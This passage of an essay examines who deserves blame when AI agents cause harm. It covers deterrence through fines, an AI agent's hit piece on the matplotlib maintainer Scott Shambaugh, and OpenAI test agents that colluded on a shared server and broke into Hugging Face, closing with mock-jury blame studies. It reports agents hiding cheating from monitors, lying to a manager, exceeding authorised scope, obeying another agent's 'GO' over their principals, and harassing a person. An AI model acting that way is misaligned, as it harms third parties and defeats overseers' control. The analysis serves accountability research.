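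Deterrence may require much less of an agent than retribution does. In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor discuss acts by AI agents that would be crimes if a person committed them, but for which no human is at fault. They accept that current AI agents are not fit for retribution. But an agent that chooses its actions by comparing costs and benefits could respond to a penalty if the penalty counts as a cost in its calculations. It would not have to feel ashamed or understand why the act was wrong. The economist Gary Becker described human criminals as weighing costs and benefits in 1968, and this description may fit some machines better than it fits people, who lose their tempers and misjudge the odds.

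Suppose an automated company trades shares. Its agent discovers that it can push up a price by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, which is illegal in many countries. Doing this once earns $400,000. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and the fine is $1 million, including any profit the company has to give back. The expected fine is 10 per cent of $1 million, or $100,000, so the expected gain is $300,000. If the agent's only goal is to make money for the company, it will break the law.

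The regulator has to set a fine above $4 million to deter it, because 10 per cent of $4 million is $400,000. A fine of $5 million would work only if the company can pay and the agent can't hide what it is doing.

| Invented figures, in dollars | Chance of being caught | Amount the company would lose | Expected loss | Expected gain from the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1 million | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
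| Fine of 5 million, which the company can pay | 10% | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | −100,000 |
| Fine of 5 million, but the company has only 1.5 million | 10% | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Fine of 5 million, which the company can pay, after spending 80,000 on concealment | 2% | 5,000,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 |

If the company has only $1.5 million, raising the fine above that amount achieves nothing. The regulator would have to catch the trick more than about 27 per cent of the time to make it unprofitable. This is a familiar problem with small companies, and limited liability makes it worse. Kargieman's insurance would help, because an insurer with $5 million at stake would want to know how the agent traded before setting the premium.

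Concealment is the more worrying problem. The agent in the last row responded to the fine, as an economist would predict, but by hiding the trick instead of giving it up. Something similar happened in training in 2025, when OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it. In an earlier experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulated company under pressure to make money. It often traded on an illegal tip and then lied about this to its manager. It was less likely to make the trade when the researchers told it that it would probably be caught, though it sometimes did so anyway. GPT-4 is now an old model, and no real money was involved.

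A fine also has to influence whatever chooses the trades. If the agent's goal is to maximise trading profit, and the company pays fines from a separate account that the agent never sees, the fine will deter only the owners. They can then have the agent retrained or replaced, much as a farmer mends his fence after paying for the wheat his animals trampled. This may well be enough, but the owners, rather than the agent, will have responded to the law.

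Even an agent that the fine does affect would treat it as a price. To the trading agent, a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million is equivalent to a $100,000 fee for permission to manipulate the market. A fine is supposed to differ from a fee because it also condemns what the person did. Schlick held that the responsible party is the one whose motives punishment can alter. On that view the trading agent would be responsible, but so would a dog that learns to stay off the sofa. So Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal may be a good way to control AI agents, but its success would not show that any of them deserved the penalty.

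Incapacitation requires even less of a machine, since a court can have it switched off whether or not it responds to penalties. Pereboom has long defended something similar for people. He thinks nobody deserves to suffer, so he compares locking up a dangerous criminal to quarantining someone who has a serious disease through no fault of their own. This seems about right for a machine that understands nothing, though many readers find it a cold way to treat a human being.

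An automated company is in one way easier to dissolve than an ordinary one, because it has no staff to put out of work. When the American accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after being convicted of obstructing justice in 2002, tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

But dissolving the company does not necessarily stop the agent. The Buenos Aires computer scientists point out that an AI system can run in many copies at once. The lower house's bill provides for registration within 24 hours, so unless the registry checks, the same program could be running a new company the next day. A court would have to order the owners to stop using the program anywhere, and then check whether they obeyed.

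### Making people answer for it

A rival approach gives the machine no legal status and attributes its conduct to people. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend a version of it in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Liability often depends on what someone intended. If a newspaper's chatbot invents a scandal about a politician, the chatbot may have had no intention and the publisher may have known nothing about it, so a test of intent could leave no one liable. Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should instead ask whether the people who built and used the system took reasonable care, and that a company should not owe the public less care because it has replaced an employee with a program. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt on much the same principle.

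The great advantage of this approach is that it sanctions people, who care about being sanctioned. It also doesn't require a theory of machine minds. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued that criminal punishment of an AI might be made coherent but would have serious drawbacks, and that modest changes to existing law would solve most of the problem. They suggested, among other things, that the law require a named person to be responsible for certain AI systems. The change that Bullrich announced in August takes a similar approach.

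A named person can be a poor safeguard, however. Imagine a retired bookkeeper in Córdoba who agrees, for a small monthly fee, to be the human administrator of 300 automated companies, though she cannot follow what any of them does. When one of them cheats its customers, she has to answer for it in court, and the owners register another company. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car designed to take the force of a crash. The bookkeeper did wrong by promising supervision she could not provide. But if the owners chose her because she would not look closely, they are much more to blame than she is.

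A better rule would make the owners pay for any harm the company's assets don't cover, and would reserve prison for people who knew what the agent was doing or deliberately avoided finding out. Careful owners might sometimes have to pay, but that is no great injustice, since they would have kept the profits if the agent had behaved well. The rule would discourage some investors, which is presumably why Milei wants limited liability, but they would be the ones who thought the agent worth running only if somebody else bore the risk.

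## AI agents that caused harm in 2026 and whom people blame

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on the software developer Scott Shambaugh, and nobody knew who had started it. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted within ten days that the agents were its own. Both incidents raise the same questions: whether the agents controlled what they did, whether they knew they were doing wrong, whether they could give reasons, and whether any sanction could affect them.

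### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". PC Gamer reports that Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent behind the account called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run their own AI agents. It looked into Shambaugh's history and published a blog post about him. According to *When Bots Byte Back*, the post accused him of discrimination, insecurity and ego-driven gatekeeping. In *Misaligned PRs*, the blogger Matt says the agent later apologised.

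The agent's complaint was partly true, since Shambaugh had turned the agent away for not being human. But he had a decent reason, because the project sets aside easy tasks so that beginners can learn, and he had spent longer writing this one up than it would have taken him to do it. None of this justified the agent's speculation about his insecurity.

It is unknown whether the agent controlled what it did. Shambaugh considered two explanations in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A person might have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the attack might have resulted from its "soul" document, a file describing an OpenClaw agent's personality that both the owner and the agent can edit. The standard version includes a statement that the agent is "becoming someone" and instructions to have opinions and be resourceful.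 Shambaugh thought such an agent might take a rejection as an attack on its purpose.

The owner later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's post about this, copied on Longterm Wiki, the owner describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The owner also said that it had acted with little oversight. That favours the second explanation, but an owner who had ordered the attack would probably say the same. Even if nobody ordered it, Fischer and Ravizza would want to see a pattern of responding to reasons, including moral ones, which a single apology doesn't establish.

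It is also unknown whether the agent knew it was doing wrong. It wrote as if it had been wronged, and someone who sincerely thinks he is exposing prejudice does not know he is doing wrong, though he may be at fault for not checking. The agent's apology is little help, because an agent's confession is weak evidence of what was happening inside it when it acted.

The agent partly meets the condition about reasons. Its post is one long justification, and Smith's account of answerability allows for bad justifications. Shambaugh replied to it point by point. But nobody can tell whether the reasons in the post were the ones that led the agent to write it.

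No sanction could really have affected the agent, because its owner could have given the same program a new name in a few minutes. The agent did have a name, a blog and a reputation among programmers, which is more than a chatbot has if it starts afresh with every user.

The case against the owner is much clearer, because the owner chose to let the agent publish without supervision and could have stopped it at any time. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared, and the owner did not explain why. The owner may not have been watching, but that would itself be a fault. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Because the owner remained anonymous, Shambaugh still had no named person to sue or be angry with.

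The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that included quotations an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened. This was the second time an AI's false statements about the affair had been published, but this time everyone knew which editors were responsible.

Shambaugh thought it made little difference whether a person or the agent had decided on the attack. The danger is the same either way, since one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. But the difference matters for blame, because an owner who ordered the attack meant to hurt him, while an owner who supervised the agent badly was careless.

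### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back hidden text as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days spent at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face between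 11 and 13 July.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. They had already worked out the hidden text by a shortcut, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They hoped that material at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

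Evidence from August contradicts Fortune's July report that the AI had not known it was hacking and had only been completing a task (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that the user had authorised them to attack only the practice target. One noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the break-in was part of its task. Many of the agents therefore meet the knowledge condition, at least in the sense that they had the information and used it in their reasoning.

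It is less certain how many of the agents knew that the attack was forbidden. The investigators searched only 10 to 30 of about 1,300 records for this question. They also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An agent could also know that the attack was forbidden without knowing that it was wrong, though some of the agents did call it unethical.

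One agent might have an excuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agent stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though somebody in charge had authorised it. An employee who let an impatient colleague overrule his employer would have little excuse. The agent has a slightly better one, because its developers had trained it to cooperate with other agents on some tasks and had not taught it well enough whom to trust.

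The best evidence that the agents had control is that some of them showed restraint. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. A second proposed to the others that it email a real researcher from a hacked account to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as manipulative. A third could have deleted machines that Hugging Face was using and did not, though it kept using stolen credentials. But such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

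For Fischer and Ravizza, an agent that recognises good reasons need only be able to act on one in some possible situation. By that standard, the agents probably had control. Alfred Mele objected that the standard is too easy to meet, since it would attribute control to a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The refusals at Hugging Face are better evidence of control than the man's ability to flee a fire, because they happened in much the same circumstances as the attack. However, one agent's refusal shows what another could have done only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and perhaps only if they are the same agent.

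The agents could give reasons, and they wrote their reasoning down before they acted, which makes it more useful than an apology composed afterwards. About 7 per cent of the records contain commands that the agents had faked, but the investigators found only small trials of the technique, and the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. But the agents explained themselves only to one another. The investigators searched all the records for agents that thought of alerting a human, found between three and six, and saw none that tried. Nobody could question the main model later because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

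That measure contains the model, as a court order to switch off a machine would, but there is no sign that any agent cared about it. The agents did seem to be influenced by the penalty of failing the test, but many believed they had already failed. Some of these agents gave up their remaining chances so they could run risky experiments for the others. One described its "own utility" as "maybe already near zero" and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. Threatening such an agent with failure would have little effect.

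OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using the internal server to do both, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic took the server down. The company rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. It had software that monitors models' reasoning, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them.

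OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Its staff had seen the board in May, so this is a poor excuse for the company, though it may excuse a particular manager.

| Condition | MJ Rathbun | Its owner | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unknown | Met | Probably met, if one copy's refusal is evidence about another | Met |
| Knowledge of wrongdoing | Unknown | Unknown before the attack, probably met during the six days after it | Met by many | Partly met, since staff saw warnings whose meaning leaders missed |
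| Ability to give reasons | Partly met | Partly met, with no explanation of the six days | Met | Met |
| Exposure to sanction | Not met | Not met while anonymous | Not met | Met |

Of the four, only OpenAI meets every condition at least in part. It can lose money and customers, and a court can summon it.

### Which thing acted

People who blame "the AI" for the break-in could mean several things. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public also uses.

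If the model is the agent that acted, then the same agent both joined the attack and refused to join it. That is possible, since a person can steal in the morning and resist temptation in the afternoon. On this view, OpenAI's training looks like a bad upbringing. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced it. But blaming the model also means blaming copies that took no part in the attack. On the afternoon of 11 July, other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were presumably helping people with tasks such as writing cover letters. Those copies had no information about what was happening at Hugging Face, and it is hard to see what they did wrong.

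Blaming each running copy for its own conduct avoids this problem and allows finer judgments. The copy that kept out of the attack is innocent, and the ones that assigned work to dozens of others are guiltier than one that joined in the last hour and followed instructions. But the evidence of control becomes weaker, because one copy's good conduct does not prove that another could have behaved well too. Most of the guilty copies are also no longer running. A large share of the copies stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Before that, one copy had passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time left. The second copy took over the plans, but it would be odd to blame it for what the first had done.

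The group as a whole could also be blamed. Its members divided the work, appointed coordinators and let one another veto risky steps. Investigators doubt that any single copy could have achieved everything the group did. In Christian List's example, a company's directors sold a heater that none of them would have approved alone. Similarly, these agents carried out an attack that few of them would have started. Holding the group responsible would stop each of the 700 agents from excusing itself on the grounds that the attack would have happened without it.

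But the group was not much of an agent. Some members ignored requests to pause and obstructed the others. They could veto an email, but unlike a board of directors, they had no procedure for deciding whether to attack Hugging Face. A riot is probably a closer comparison than a company. People say that a mob burned down a shop, but they put the individual rioters on trial. Someone who locked several thousand angry people in a stadium with one exit would also be partly to blame for a riot there. Similarly, the more the harm depended on the agents being in a group, the worse OpenAI's role seems, because it had started tens of thousands of persistent agents at once, many of them with impossible tasks, and given them a shared server.

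Finally, the thing that acted might be a model together with its instructions and the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. By the test used on the coat-selling robots, a great deal depended on the set-up, which OpenAI had chosen. The model could still be at fault, though, because a better one might have behaved well without being told to.

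This answer is almost unavoidable in Shambaugh's case. The owner kept changing the model while the agent's name and accounts stayed the same, so if MJ Rathbun was a single agent throughout, it cannot have been a model. Its soul document was then part of the attacker, and what the owner did wrong depends largely on who wrote it. If the owner added a line about fighting back, the owner helped shape the character that Shambaugh encountered. If the agent added the line itself, the owner was at fault for letting it edit the document and not checking the changes.

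The best candidate for moral blame seems to be a running copy of the model together with its instructions, since that is the smallest thing that had both the knowledge and the reasons behind the attack. Examining the model and the set-up is more useful for preventing the next attack, because those will still exist when the copy has gone.

### What experiments show about public blame

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, MJ Rathbun, against him, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. This is his impression rather than survey data, but it suggests that many readers treated the agent as a party to a quarrel.

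*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of when people see machines as moral agents. Most of the studies relied on signs such as blame, because researchers have only recently developed a direct measure. People's perceptions varied with how human the machine's behaviour seemed, with their own age and culture, and with the setting, such as a military one. Overall, people saw machines as having, in the review's words, "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency.

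Results also vary with the kind of accident. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations they tested.

In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when they are told it cannot be legally at fault. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and fixed their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, in which an AI system played a part in a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, the leak of a manuscript or the loss of business data. Participants first learned three tests of legal fault: whether a party had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without it,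 and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. In the next round, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 69 (36.3 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One of the 69 thought the AI had a certain latitude of its own. Another gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data, and gave the company none because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

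Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way in the first round, but their answers diverged after that. The last column shows what a victim who lost $100,000 would recover if a court simply deducted the victim's own share of the fault.

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | n/a |
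| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a | $90,000 |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a | $88,000 |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a | $75,000 |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, even though the company had deployed the AI that C had just blamed.

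Nguyen and colleagues call this movement blame leakage. Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 of the usable answers, and in 71 of these (73 per cent) some of it moved to the victim or the user. That count treats B's answer as leakage, which is fair only if the company should take responsibility for everything its AI did. Excluding answers that only scaled the shares up, leakage remained in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). Even this figure may be somewhat too high, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, and some of the movement may have been people changing their minds. Participants also answered a survey individually, without hearing from lawyers or other jurors.

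Himma claims that praise and blame make sense only toward beings with feelings. The researchers also asked participants how far the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. Two-thirds gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. None of the participants' ratings had more than a weak link with how much they blamed the AI, so people do not seem to blame machines mainly because they imagine that machines can suffer. Himma could reply that this blame is irrational, and the experiment cannot show that he is wrong.

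Such findings are generally hard to use in deciding who deserves blame, because a friendlier face could make people more inclined to see a robot as a moral agent without changing what the robot understands.

The findings have some value as moral evidence. Participants in the mock-jury study also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. Where these answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, participants gave that party at least as much of the blame 84 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. So their verdicts mostly followed considerations that philosophers also think relevant. They were much less consistent about amounts, since parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37.3 per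 cent of the time. This is a reason not to take any one person's figure, such as 15 per cent for an AI, too literally.

### Whether owners escape

Critics warn that blaming machines lets their owners off. The participant who gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault and the company none did this. In an earlier experiment that Nguyen and colleagues describe, people read about real AI failures. When the story involved a moral violation, they thought the AI had done more wrong, but they did not think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users. Companies have an interest in encouraging people to blame the AI. OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", which is true but could easily leave readers thinking that no human was at fault. To its credit, OpenAI also describes, in the same document, the signals its staff missed.

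The reply is that blame can be shared without being reduced, as it was between Victor Frankenstein and his creature. An agent that knew it had no permission to attack Hugging Face does not make the people who let the tests continue after the alert in June any less to blame. The mock-jury study cannot refute this, because its form required the shares of blame to add up to 100, so participants could not say that the company and the AI were both entirely to blame.

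The reply is sound, but who pays matters to the victim, and people who are angry with a machine may not look any further. The law has long dealt with this problem by holding employers liable for their employees' faults. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent. The court added the two shares together. The total of 64 per cent was above the state's threshold of 60, so the employer became liable for the victim's entire compensation, even though the employee was also at fault. A court could treat an AI agent's share in the same way, and a company could not avoid liability by arguing that its program acted autonomously, just as it cannot do so by arguing that its drivers make their own decisions.

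Nguyen and colleagues propose a related rule for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. The victim could collect full compensation from either, and the two could then divide the cost between themselves. One worry is that jurors would invent fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In a third round, the researchers taught some participants legal rules under which a small change in the percentages greatly changes who pays. Only 10 of these participants' 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who pays, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not learned the rules. The proposal would help when blame moves from the AI to a user with no money, but not when it moves to the victim, who alone received the AI's share in 23 of the 97 answers.

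Neither rule would have helped Shambaugh, because both require an identifiable defendant. The owner of MJ Rathbun did not need to blame the agent, since an anonymous account gave better protection than any argument about machine responsibility could. Requiring a traceable owner for every agent that publishes under its own name would remove that protection, and people could still blame the agent too.
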